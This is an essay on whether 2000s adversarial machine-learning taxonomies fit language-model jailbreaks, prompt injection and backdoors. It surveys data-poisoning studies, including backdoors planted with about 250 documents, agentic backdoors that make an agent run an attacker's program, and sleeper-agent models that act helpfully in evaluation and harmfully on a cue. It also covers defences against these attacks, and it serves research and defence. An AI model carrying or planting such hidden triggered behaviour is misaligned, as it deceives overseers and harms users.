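# Do the attack taxonomies of the 2000s fit jailbreaks, prompt injection and language model backdoors?

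## The early taxonomies and what they assumed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field took shape in the 2000s around spam filters, which sort email into wanted and unwanted, and intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. Both learn from examples, and there are people who profit when they fail. A spammer who works out how a filter learns can write messages that get past it, or send it misleading examples so that it learns to sort email wrongly.

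A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems in 2006 and extended it in 2010. Later surveys adopted much of its vocabulary. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have since faced attacks called jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors. Researchers who classify these newer attacks often still use the Berkeley terms or variants of them. How well the terms fit depends on what the Berkeley group meant by them and what kind of system it had in mind.

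### Three axes and eight cells

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses one running example, an intrusion detector that labels each network event "normal" or "intrusion". It distinguishes two terms that other researchers often used interchangeably: an intrusion targets the computer system that the detector protects, while an attack targets the learner. If a hacker trains the detector to overlook a theft of files and then steals them, the training is an attack and the theft is an intrusion.

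The fuller version came four years later, when Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, moved the illustrations from intrusion detection to spam. They sorted attacks along three axes:

- **Influence** concerns what the attacker can touch. A causative attack influences learning through control over training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits errors that the trained classifier already makes.
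- **Security violation** concerns the harm. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted as harmless (a false negative). An availability attack denies normal service, usually by getting harmless input rejected (a false positive).
- **Specificity** concerns how particular the attacker's aim is. A targeted attack needs the classifier to fail on one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack needs it to fail somewhere in a broad class of inputs.

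The paper also describes each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum. It treats the axes as independent, which gives at least eight classes of attack. Its spam examples fill the eight cells as follows.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Mis-train the filter to block normal email broadly |
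| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will pass | Flood any of several inboxes |

The causative integrity example, "the spam foretold", exploits the periodic retraining of many filters on new mail. Before a campaign begins, the spammer sends harmless decoys built from the campaign's own words in a different order. In the paper's toy example, the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned that the decoy is harmless, it passes the sales pitch too. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain on the decoys in time, and some words (the paper's example is "Viagra") point so strongly to spam that a few decoys may not make them look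 harmless. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one message to deliver and indiscriminate if any of many variants will do.

In "the rogue filter", the causative availability example, the attacker sends messages that mix spam with the ordinary vocabulary of legitimate mail. The filter trains on them as spam, learns to treat the ordinary words as evidence of spam too, and starts blocking real mail. Attacks of this kind were carried out on SpamBayes, a working filter. In "the shifty spammer", the exploratory integrity example and probably the most familiar, the spammer alters a message until the filter lets it through, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. This attack is limited because the spammer may get no feedback on whether the message arrived, and because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

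The exploratory availability cell is the odd one out, and the paper gives it two names, "the unwanted reply" in the table and "the mistaken identity" in the text. The spammer puts the victim's address in the sender field of a large mailing, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints. The paper describes this flood as non-spam, so the attack does harm without causing the filter to make a mistake. The paper concedes that attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system are not common, and suggests that someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence training probably has easier ways to do it. It offers two hypothetical cases that do involve the learner. An attacker could forge intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host, so that an automatic defence blocks that host, or could send masses of images to a filter that analyses pictures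 slowly. The second case resembles some modern attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, has a category for service disruption, and attacks in it often exploit the fact that generating text takes a lot of resources.

The definitions changed somewhat from paper to paper. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack broadly, as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable, and described exploratory attacks mainly as attempts to discover information about the learner. By 2010 an availability attack usually meant one that causes false positives, and an exploratory attack meant one that exploits misclassifications. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues used the broad wording for availability in their list of definitions and the narrow wording in the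 explanation just below it.

The same 2011 paper added a third security violation, privacy, in which the adversary obtains information from the learner and so compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. The group's 2006 paper had already warned that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential facts about its training set, and the 2010 paper listed measuring such leaks among its open problems. But leaks did not fit the older axis, because a classifier can reveal information without misclassifying anything. Huang and colleagues called privacy violations "qualitatively different" from the other two and gave them their own section. An attacker can cause one through either kind of influence, by probing a finished model or by tampering with some training examples so that the model reveals others. Adding the third violation increases the number of cells in the taxonomy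 from eight to twelve.

A larger change in the meaning of "integrity" came from outside Berkeley, in *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. The survey defined attacks on integrity as those that induce outputs or behaviours of the adversary's choosing, and kept "exploratory" for attacks made while a trained model is in use. This definition is much easier to apply to a language model because it requires only a system with outputs, whereas the 2010 definition requires a guard and something harmful that gets past it. But it also makes the word less informative, since most successful attacks make some output serve the attacker's purpose. Even an attack on availability becomes a special case, in which the adversary chooses to make the system fail to give meaningful answers.

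### Attack and defence as a game

The Berkeley group wanted to use the axes for more than labelling attacks. Barreno and colleagues modelled each attack as a game between a defender, who chooses how the system will learn, and an attacker, who alters or selects data. Many learning methods assume stationarity, which means that the data a classifier trains on and the data it later classifies come from the same distribution. An attacker with some control over either can break that assumption, and Barreno and colleagues regarded coping with this as the central problem of secure learning.

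The exploratory game runs in this order. (The names A(eval) and A(train) follow the 2011 restatement by Huang and colleagues.)

1. The defender chooses H, a procedure that turns a set of labelled examples into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses A(eval), a procedure for producing the inputs on which the classifier will have to work.
3. H takes a training set X, from a source that the attacker does not influence, and produces a classifier f.
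4. A(eval) shapes the evaluation data E, using whatever the attacker knows about X and f. That can be everything, or only what the attacker learns by sending queries.
5. For each input x in E with true label y, the cost C(x, f(x), y) depends on the input, the classifier's answer and the right answer. The sum of C over all of E is the result of the game.

The causative game differs at step 2, where the attacker also chooses A(train), a procedure that shapes the training set X. The later steps are the same, but f now derives partly from data that the attacker supplied. The attacker still chooses A(eval) as well. In "the spam foretold", A(train) produces the decoy messages and A(eval) produces the campaign itself. In both games the defender commits to H first, and the attacker may know H when choosing.

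The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine where the cost falls. Suppose that spam is labeled 1 and wanted mail 0, and that E holds 100 messages, 40 of them spam. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, C might be one point for every spam message that f labels 0, so the defender loses 15 points if 15 get through. For a targeted integrity attack, nearly all the cost is assigned to a single spam message. If f misses that message, the defender loses almost everything at stake, even if f catches the other 39. For an availability attack, the cost is assigned to the 60 wanted messages instead, either spread across them or concentrated on the one that the attacker wants to suppress.

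These games are one-shot, but there is also an iterated version, in which the players see the results of earlier rounds and try to keep their total cost down. This is closer to how a real spam filter works, since it retrains while spammers adapt. It also lets a patient attacker shift the classifier gradually.

### What the 2010 paper assumed

Barreno and colleagues explicitly limited their analysis to binary classification, in which the system labels each input harmful or benign. SpamBayes itself did not quite fit, because it has a third label, "unsure". The researchers argued that errors are hard to analyse with more than two classes, and that most systems in practice draw one basic line anyway, such as between mail the user will see and mail that stays hidden. They left classifiers with several classes or a numerical output to future work, and a paragraph of free text is further from the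 binary case than either.

They also assumed that the learner can get true labels, both for its training data and for calculating cost. A person might sort the training messages by hand, or an engineer might run a suspicious program on a test machine to see what it does. Without the true label y, the cost C(x, f(x), y) can't be calculated, so the game has no result. Labelling spam is fairly easy, since a recipient can usually say whether a message was wanted. It is harder to label a chatbot's answer to a question about lethal doses of a medicine, because the same answer may be appropriate for a nurse but not for someone else.

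The paper treats the attacker as a separate party whose gain is normally the defender's loss. It describes exact opposition as a convenience and says that its arguments extend to any cost functions. But it does require two opposed parties, since attacker and defender "would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned". The scheme therefore excludes a system that does harm when nobody tried to make it do so. The person whose mail the filter sorts appears throughout as someone to protect. The paper assumes that the attacker knows a lot, including the learning algorithm, on the ordinary security principle that it is better to overestimate an opponent.

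The last assumption is that the classifier guards something other than itself, which is easy to miss because it is built into the definitions. Barreno and colleagues defined the integrity goal as preventing attackers from reaching "system assets" and the availability goal as preventing them from interfering with normal operation. In their examples, a virus author wants a virus to pass the detector and take control of the machine behind it, and an unscrupulous merchant wants a detector to block customers from reaching a competitor's web shop. In both cases, the classifier's label matters only because of what it lets in or keeps out.

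### How language models differ

A language model produces text, and its developer trains it in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, explains that deep learning models in general discover patterns for themselves through this process, and that nobody writes the rules by hand.

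After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. The developer therefore trains it further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Many developers also add separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs, and these filters resemble the classifiers of the 2000s far more closely than the model does.

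Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes. The context is the text the model receives each time it responds. It can include standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, and documents that the surrounding software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and continues it.

Language models can also use tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out (a web search, say, or a command on a computer), and the result goes back into the context. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes models linked to company databases and documents, and others that browse the web or operate a command line. A model that acts through tools is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously,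 which gives people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

A language model takes in data from many more parties than a spam filter does. Strangers wrote most of the pre-training text. The developer and its contractors supply the examples for later training. The user writes the questions, and anyone may have written the web page or email that an agent opens on the user's behalf. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly distinguishes an attacker who can only send prompts and read the replies from one who controls outside content that the system may later retrieve, such as web pages, PDFs, emails or code repositories.

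Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors enter a system at different points. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content it was trained or configured to refuse. The user may only need to rephrase a request or break it into smaller steps, and the *International AI Safety Report* says both methods still work some of the time. In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a line in an email that tells the recipient's assistant to forward other messages. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what the model learns.

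Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* defines it as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, so a jailbreak can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* distinguishes the two by how the instructions arrive, through external data in prompt injection and directly from the user in a jailbreak. This narrower usage has the advantage of separating jailbreaks, in which the user works against limits set by the developer, from attacks by an outsider against the user. Attacks in which users themselves enter instructions that override the operator's are usually called direct prompt injection.

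### What it would take for the scheme to fit

The claims that the Berkeley papers made for their axes provide three tests of whether those axes fit newer attacks. Passing them takes more than finding some sense in which a jailbreak is "exploratory".

The mildest assumption is that each attack should have one clear cell. Barreno and colleagues described their classes as distinct, so a reader who knows what an attacker did and why should be able to say which class the attack belongs to. This has to apply to a particular attack with a particular aim, not to a whole technique. Their table of earlier research places one theoretical study of corrupted training data in all four causative cells, because the study's analysis covered all four, and they saw no difficulty in that. So prompt injection's ability to serve several purposes does not count against the scheme.

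Recent classifications disagree partly because they classify kinds of attack without specifying the case. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists prompt injection as an attack on confidentiality and jailbreaks as attacks on integrity, while NIST lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. Specifying the case removes much of the disagreement: an injected instruction that forwards private mail violates privacy, and one that falsifies a summary violates integrity. A taxonomy has a problem when a fully specified attack fits no category, or fits two equally well. The cryptography paper also records whether an attack's effect lasts and whether the attacker is a user, a third party or someone in the supply chain. The Berkeley scheme has no axis for either, which suggests that classifying attacks by stage and goal was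 not enough.

A harder test is whether the cell determines the game. According to the 2010 paper, influence determines the structure of the game and the sequence of moves, and the other two axes determine the general shape of the cost. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a book chapter that builds on both papers, repeats that the taxonomy determines the game's structure and its cost model. An attack on a language model passes only if someone can write down who moves when, and a cost function C(x, f(x), y) whose sum identifies the harm in question. An attack can have an obvious cell and still fail, either because neither game contains the attacker's decisive move or because nobody can say what y is. In either case, the attack can still be assigned to a cell, but without the analysis that made the cell useful.

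The third test is whether the cell points to a defence. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a table that matched defences to cells. Against causative attacks they proposed regularization, a penalty on complicated classifiers that limits how far the attacker's examples can shift the result. For targeted causative attacks they added randomization, because a partly random boundary makes it harder to get one exact point onto the wrong side. Against exploratory attacks they proposed hiding information about the classifier. They called this work speculative, and the 2010 paper, which arranged its defences by influence, still described defences as tentative. But the axes did pick out real differences between attacks. When the researchers screened training messages for harmful effects on SpamBayes, they caught every indiscriminate attack message but missed most of the targeted ones.

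A fair test of the old taxonomy is whether attacks in the same cell respond to the same sort of defence. It shouldn't be judged on how well those defences work, since many defences against attacks on language models work poorly however the attacks are classified. Jailbreaks and prompt injection can share a cell, because both leave training alone, which makes them exploratory, and both can be attacks on integrity in the broad sense used in 2016. Yet the *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* gives two lists of defences with no item in common. The defences against a user who sends prompts are refusal training, rate limits, output filtering, abuse monitoring and detectors for injected prompts. Those against an outsider who plants content are labels that record where material came from, lists of approved sources, isolation of untrusted text, filtering of retrieved content, and tight limits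 on the model's permissions.

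## Data poisoning and backdoors: attacks on training then and now

Data poisoning should be the easiest case for the Berkeley scheme, since anyone who slips documents into a language model's training set carries out a causative attack. The Berkeley group also chose causative attacks for its experiments, partly because only systems that learn are vulnerable to them. Barreno and colleagues ran those experiments on the spam filter SpamBayes, and newer results can be compared with theirs.

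### Ten emails in a thousand

SpamBayes uses its training mail to score how strongly each token (a word or other string, such as a misspelling) suggests spam. It combines the scores of a message's tokens to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure. In the dictionary attack, an indiscriminate form of "the rogue filter", the attacker sends spam containing an enormous vocabulary. When SpamBayes trains on this spam, almost every word in ordinary email starts to suggest spam.

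Barreno and colleagues compared three vocabularies for the attack emails. The optimal attack uses every possible token, which no real attacker could manage. The other two attacks approximate it. One uses the 90,000 most common tokens from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and the other uses the dictionary from the spelling checker Aspell. The training inbox held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and attack emails made up 1% of it. The table shows how the filter then labelled legitimate mail.

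| Training inbox | Legitimate (correct) | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell attack | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet attack | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Optimal attack | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Any of the three, after the RONI defence | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

The Usenet word list did more damage than the Aspell dictionary because it includes slang and misspellings that appear in real mail. Even the Aspell attack would make the filter useless in practice, since its owner would have to search the spam folder by hand for missing messages.

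In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular email and tries to guess its words in advance. The filter recognised only 5.8% of the target emails as legitimate when the attacker guessed half the words, and none when the attacker guessed all of them.

The defence in the last row of the table, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small classifier without the message and another with it, then tests both on the same set of messages, whose correct labels the defender knows. If the second classifier does markedly worse, the defender leaves the message out of the training set. The defender sets the limit in advance by measuring how much ordinary messages change the result and going three standard deviations below the median.

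RONI rejected every dictionary message from all three vocabularies. Against the focused attack, it caught 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Even then, the filter labelled 66% of the target emails spam. Barreno and colleagues think this is probably because a dictionary attack harms so many kinds of mail that the harm shows up in any quiz, whereas a focused attack harms one future email that the quiz messages may not resemble. Both are causative attacks on availability and differ only in specificity.

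### Ways into the training data

Spammers can reach a spam filter's training set by sending mail, while attackers have several routes to a language model's training data, the largest of which is the public web. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would come to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. They also pointed out that some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a lapsed address can decide what later downloaders receive from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, at about $60.

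Attackers could also poison training data through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a comment is to end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus must try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments instead of posting any, and they used the filters of one open corpus, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.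 Using the same method, they ruled out online advertisements as a route because web crawlers don't save the text of the ads.

Outsiders have less access to the later stages of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that few people have studied how practical this is. They also review experiments that assume the attacker has access. Wan and colleagues (2023) attacked instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, and needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked the human feedback from which a model learns which answers people prefer. The poisoned feedback created a trigger that made the model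 comply with harmful requests.

In Barreno and colleagues' account, an attacker can choose the messages but not their labels if the defender labels the training data carefully by hand. The dictionary attack works within this limit, since its emails are labeled correctly. For language models, whether the limit applies depends on the stage of training the attacker targets. It doesn't apply in pre-training, because whoever writes a document also supplies the tokens that the model learns to predict. It also doesn't apply when a dishonest rater gives human feedback, because the rater controls the label directly.

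### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe a poisoner's power as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for instance, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack requires a fixed percentage, the attacker must poison more documents as models grow, which makes the attack less practical.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

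Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

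Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

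Later studies have tested other behaviours, and 250 poisoned documents were not enough for all of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and then turned them into agents that work at a computer's command line. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never did so. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and the more effective of two triggers, the largest model did so in 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With the other trigger, it did so at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts.

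Hu and colleagues' result is not a failed replication, because they measured a specific action after several more rounds of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pre-training. But Hu and colleagues' smaller runs also do not show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 such documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the spread.

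Evidence from fine-tuning is also mixed. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in open-weight agents, found, as Souly and colleagues did, that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also began to misbehave without the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a more diffuse effect, in which a "teacher" model passes on harmful tendencies through the examples it supplies. In training sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones had no effect, and between 750 and 3,000 had a weak effect that did not appear in every run. For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share, but the number required depends on the behaviour.

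### One move in training, another in use

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association during training, and its trigger later appears in the model's input. The causative game already covers both steps, since the attacker chooses both A(train) and A(eval).

The Berkeley survey includes an attack that resembles a backdoor in reverse. Newsome and colleagues (2006) attacked Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer viruses from samples. The attacker adds the same meaningless features to every malicious sample in the training data, so the program learns to treat those features as necessary to a virus. The attacker then sends the real virus without them, and the program misses it. The absence of those features has the same effect as the presence of a trigger in a language model with a backdoor.

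The attacker also does not always need to make the second move. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Anyone working on that company's machines might type such a path and unknowingly supply the trigger. The game can represent this case because A(eval) can leave the inputs unchanged. The dictionary attack also required nothing further from the attacker once the filter had trained, because the filter then misclassified the victim's ordinary mail.

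The other two axes also fit these examples. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, and it violates availability because a user who enters the trigger gets nothing usable. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program violates integrity in the broad sense used in 2016. Both are near the targeted end of the specificity axis because they do harm only on inputs that contain the trigger. A defender can write a cost function that assigns a high cost to a triggered input that produces the attacker's behaviour and no cost to anything else. The old scheme can therefore classify a simple backdoor with a recognisable result and model it as a game.

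### How little poison could be enough

The causative game also came with some theory about quantities. Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), studied a learner that succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule with an error rate of at most ε. They let an attacker control a fraction β of the training examples completely. According to Barreno and colleagues, the two proved that such an attacker can, as a general rule, make the learner fail once

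β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

A simple count gives the same formula. Suppose two rules agree everywhere except on one kind of input, which makes up a fraction ε of clean data. The attacker makes every poisoned example an input of that kind, with the label the wrong rule would give. Correctly labelled examples of that kind now make up (1 − β)ε of the training set, and wrongly labelled ones make up β. The learner cannot tell which rule is right when these amounts are equal, so β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε).

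For an error rate of 10%, ε is 0.1 and β is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A training set of 1,000 examples would then have 91 poisoned examples and 909 clean ones. About a tenth of the clean examples, also 91, are of the disputed kind, so the evidence is evenly balanced.

If the disputed inputs are those containing a trigger that occurs in one clean document in a million, the attacker needs to outweigh only those documents, so β is also about one in a million. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, no clean document contradicts the poison, and adding more clean text does not change that. On this reasoning, it is not surprising that 0.00016% of the training tokens could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters.

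This is only a consistency check. The bound gives the conditions under which an attacker can leave a learner without enough evidence, not the number of examples a particular network needs to pick up an association. It therefore does not explain why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A model with a rare backdoor would also meet Kearns and Li's standard, because its error rate over all inputs would be tiny. The bound becomes relevant only if the defender requires accuracy on the triggered inputs.

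The bound also doesn't limit how much damage a given amount of poison can do. It guarantees only that an attacker with 1% of the data can always force an error rate of about 1% on some problem. The optimal dictionary attack used 1% of the inbox and left 95% of legitimate mail mislabelled or marked unsure. SpamBayes was therefore far more fragile than it had to be, so a defence like RONI could repair most of the damage.

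When the attacker wants to make a language model worse in general, the percentage matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. With β again as the poisoned share, and Δ as the relative rise in perplexity compared with an unpoisoned model, their results roughly followed

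Δ ≈ Cβᵃ,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The exponent a was not a whole number, which is odd. If the training objective varied smoothly with the amount of poison, the model's parameters would shift in proportion to β. The clean model already sits at the lowest point of its error curve, where the slope is zero, so a small shift in parameters would normally raise the error in proportion to β². Halder and colleagues trace the discrepancy to rare examples that carry a lot of information. They did not measure backdoors, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. Still, their result fits the distinction that the specificity axis draws. Damage to everything has to compete with all the clean data, whereas damage to one rare kind of input has little to compete with.

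### Several stages of training

The causative game has one learning procedure, H, and one training set, X, but a language model goes through a sequence of procedures with data from different suppliers. The game can still describe this if H stands for the whole sequence and X for all the data, but then it doesn't show whether clean data in a later stage undoes damage from an earlier one. Barreno and colleagues' iterated game doesn't help much, because it repeats the same contest and adds up the cost of every round. The stages of training are different contests, and the cost arises only when someone uses the finished model.

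Hubinger and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to have hidden behaviour and then gave them safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the models as behaving helpfully during evaluation and turning harmful when the context contained a cue such as the current year. The behaviour survived the safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, it was more likely to survive in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues had not introduced it during pre-training. The experiment therefore left open whether the effects of poisoned web data in pre-training could survive all later training.

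Hu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive later clean training, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then trained the models in three further stages on clean data. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate averaged 30.2% after pre-training, ranging from 1.3% to 85% across three runs. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean examples and barely changed over the next two stages. Fine-tuning helped the attack, apparently because the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands.

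Other experiments found that later training does weaken the poison. In the language-switching experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor slowly faded as the model continued to train on clean text. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning examples, trained a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preferences about mathematical solutions. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's ordinary performance also fell. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million kept less than 15%.

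Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found opposite effects of model size. Larger models lost more of the bias towards a company, but were more likely to run the attacker's program. The studies differed in the planted behaviour, how it was measured and the clean training data, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A defender who knows only that an attack is causative can't tell whether the next stage of training will weaken the planted behaviour, leave it unchanged or make it appear.

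### Behaviours that have no true label

The Berkeley game calculates cost by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label y. This still more or less works for some backdoors, since gibberish is easy to recognise and a program can search an agent's output for a particular command. The bias towards a company is harder to score this way. Graf and colleagues used pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and there is no true label for which of the two a model should prefer. The researchers instead checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In effect, they used the attacker's goal in place of the true label. This works in an experiment because the researchers choose that goal themselves. A defender who doesn't know which company the attacker favours would have to compare the model with an unpoisoned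 version, which may not exist.

Poisoned training data can also look less like the behavior it produces. The decoys in "the spam foretold" contained the words of the later campaign, so a filter's owner could in principle have noticed the likeness. Hu and colleagues tested poisoned documents that either imitated an agent's conversations or described the association between trigger and command in ordinary prose. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with the imitations and 92.7% with the prose descriptions. A defender who screens the training data for suspicious conversations would therefore remove the less dangerous kind of document.

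### Defences, and models that arrive already trained

RONI belongs to the same cell as many of these attacks, but it would be a poor defence against them. Its quiz would need to include the trigger, which the defender does not know. On other inputs the poisoned models appear normal. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. RONI also tests one training example at a time. Since 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments, any single one would presumably pass. The focused attack on SpamBayes had already exposed the first of these weaknesses in 2010.

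The computing time RONI needs is a newer obstacle. It increased the training time of SpamBayes about a hundredfold, which might be tolerable for a filter that trains quickly. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 data-centre processors to pre-train their 4-billion-parameter model once, and that model is small by current standards. Repeating such a run for each suspicious document would be impractical.

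More fundamentally, RONI assumes that the defender does the training. So do the two general strategies that Barreno and colleagues offered against causative attacks: removing malicious data and making the learning algorithm less sensitive to it. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can do neither, because the supplier chose the data and the learning procedure and delivered only the trained model. The causative game starts with the defender's choice of H, which this defender never makes. Barreno and colleagues doubted that a learner could learn anything useful if the attacker had arbitrary control over all its training data. A malicious supplier has that control but also has a strong reason to make the model useful, since otherwise nobody would install it.

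*SilentCall* describes how such a model, acting as an agent, might make a hidden call to one of its tools when an ordinary cue appears in its context, while the user sees the usual reply. Cleaning the input does not help unless the defender knows which cue to remove.

Researchers have therefore turned to examining the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies more, and it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner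 cannot certify a large frontier model.

A search can also be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another method to a public reconstruction of a sleeper-agent model and found a group of prompts that resembled the trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them as a starting point. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, they distinguished almost perfectly between sleeper agents that were about to misbehave and those that were not. It also mentions a specialised form of adversarial training that, without knowledge of the trigger, removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods. Ordinary safety training is still an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, but other methods are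 now available, which qualifies the pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents* that took the failure of safety training to mean that every kind of repair would fail.

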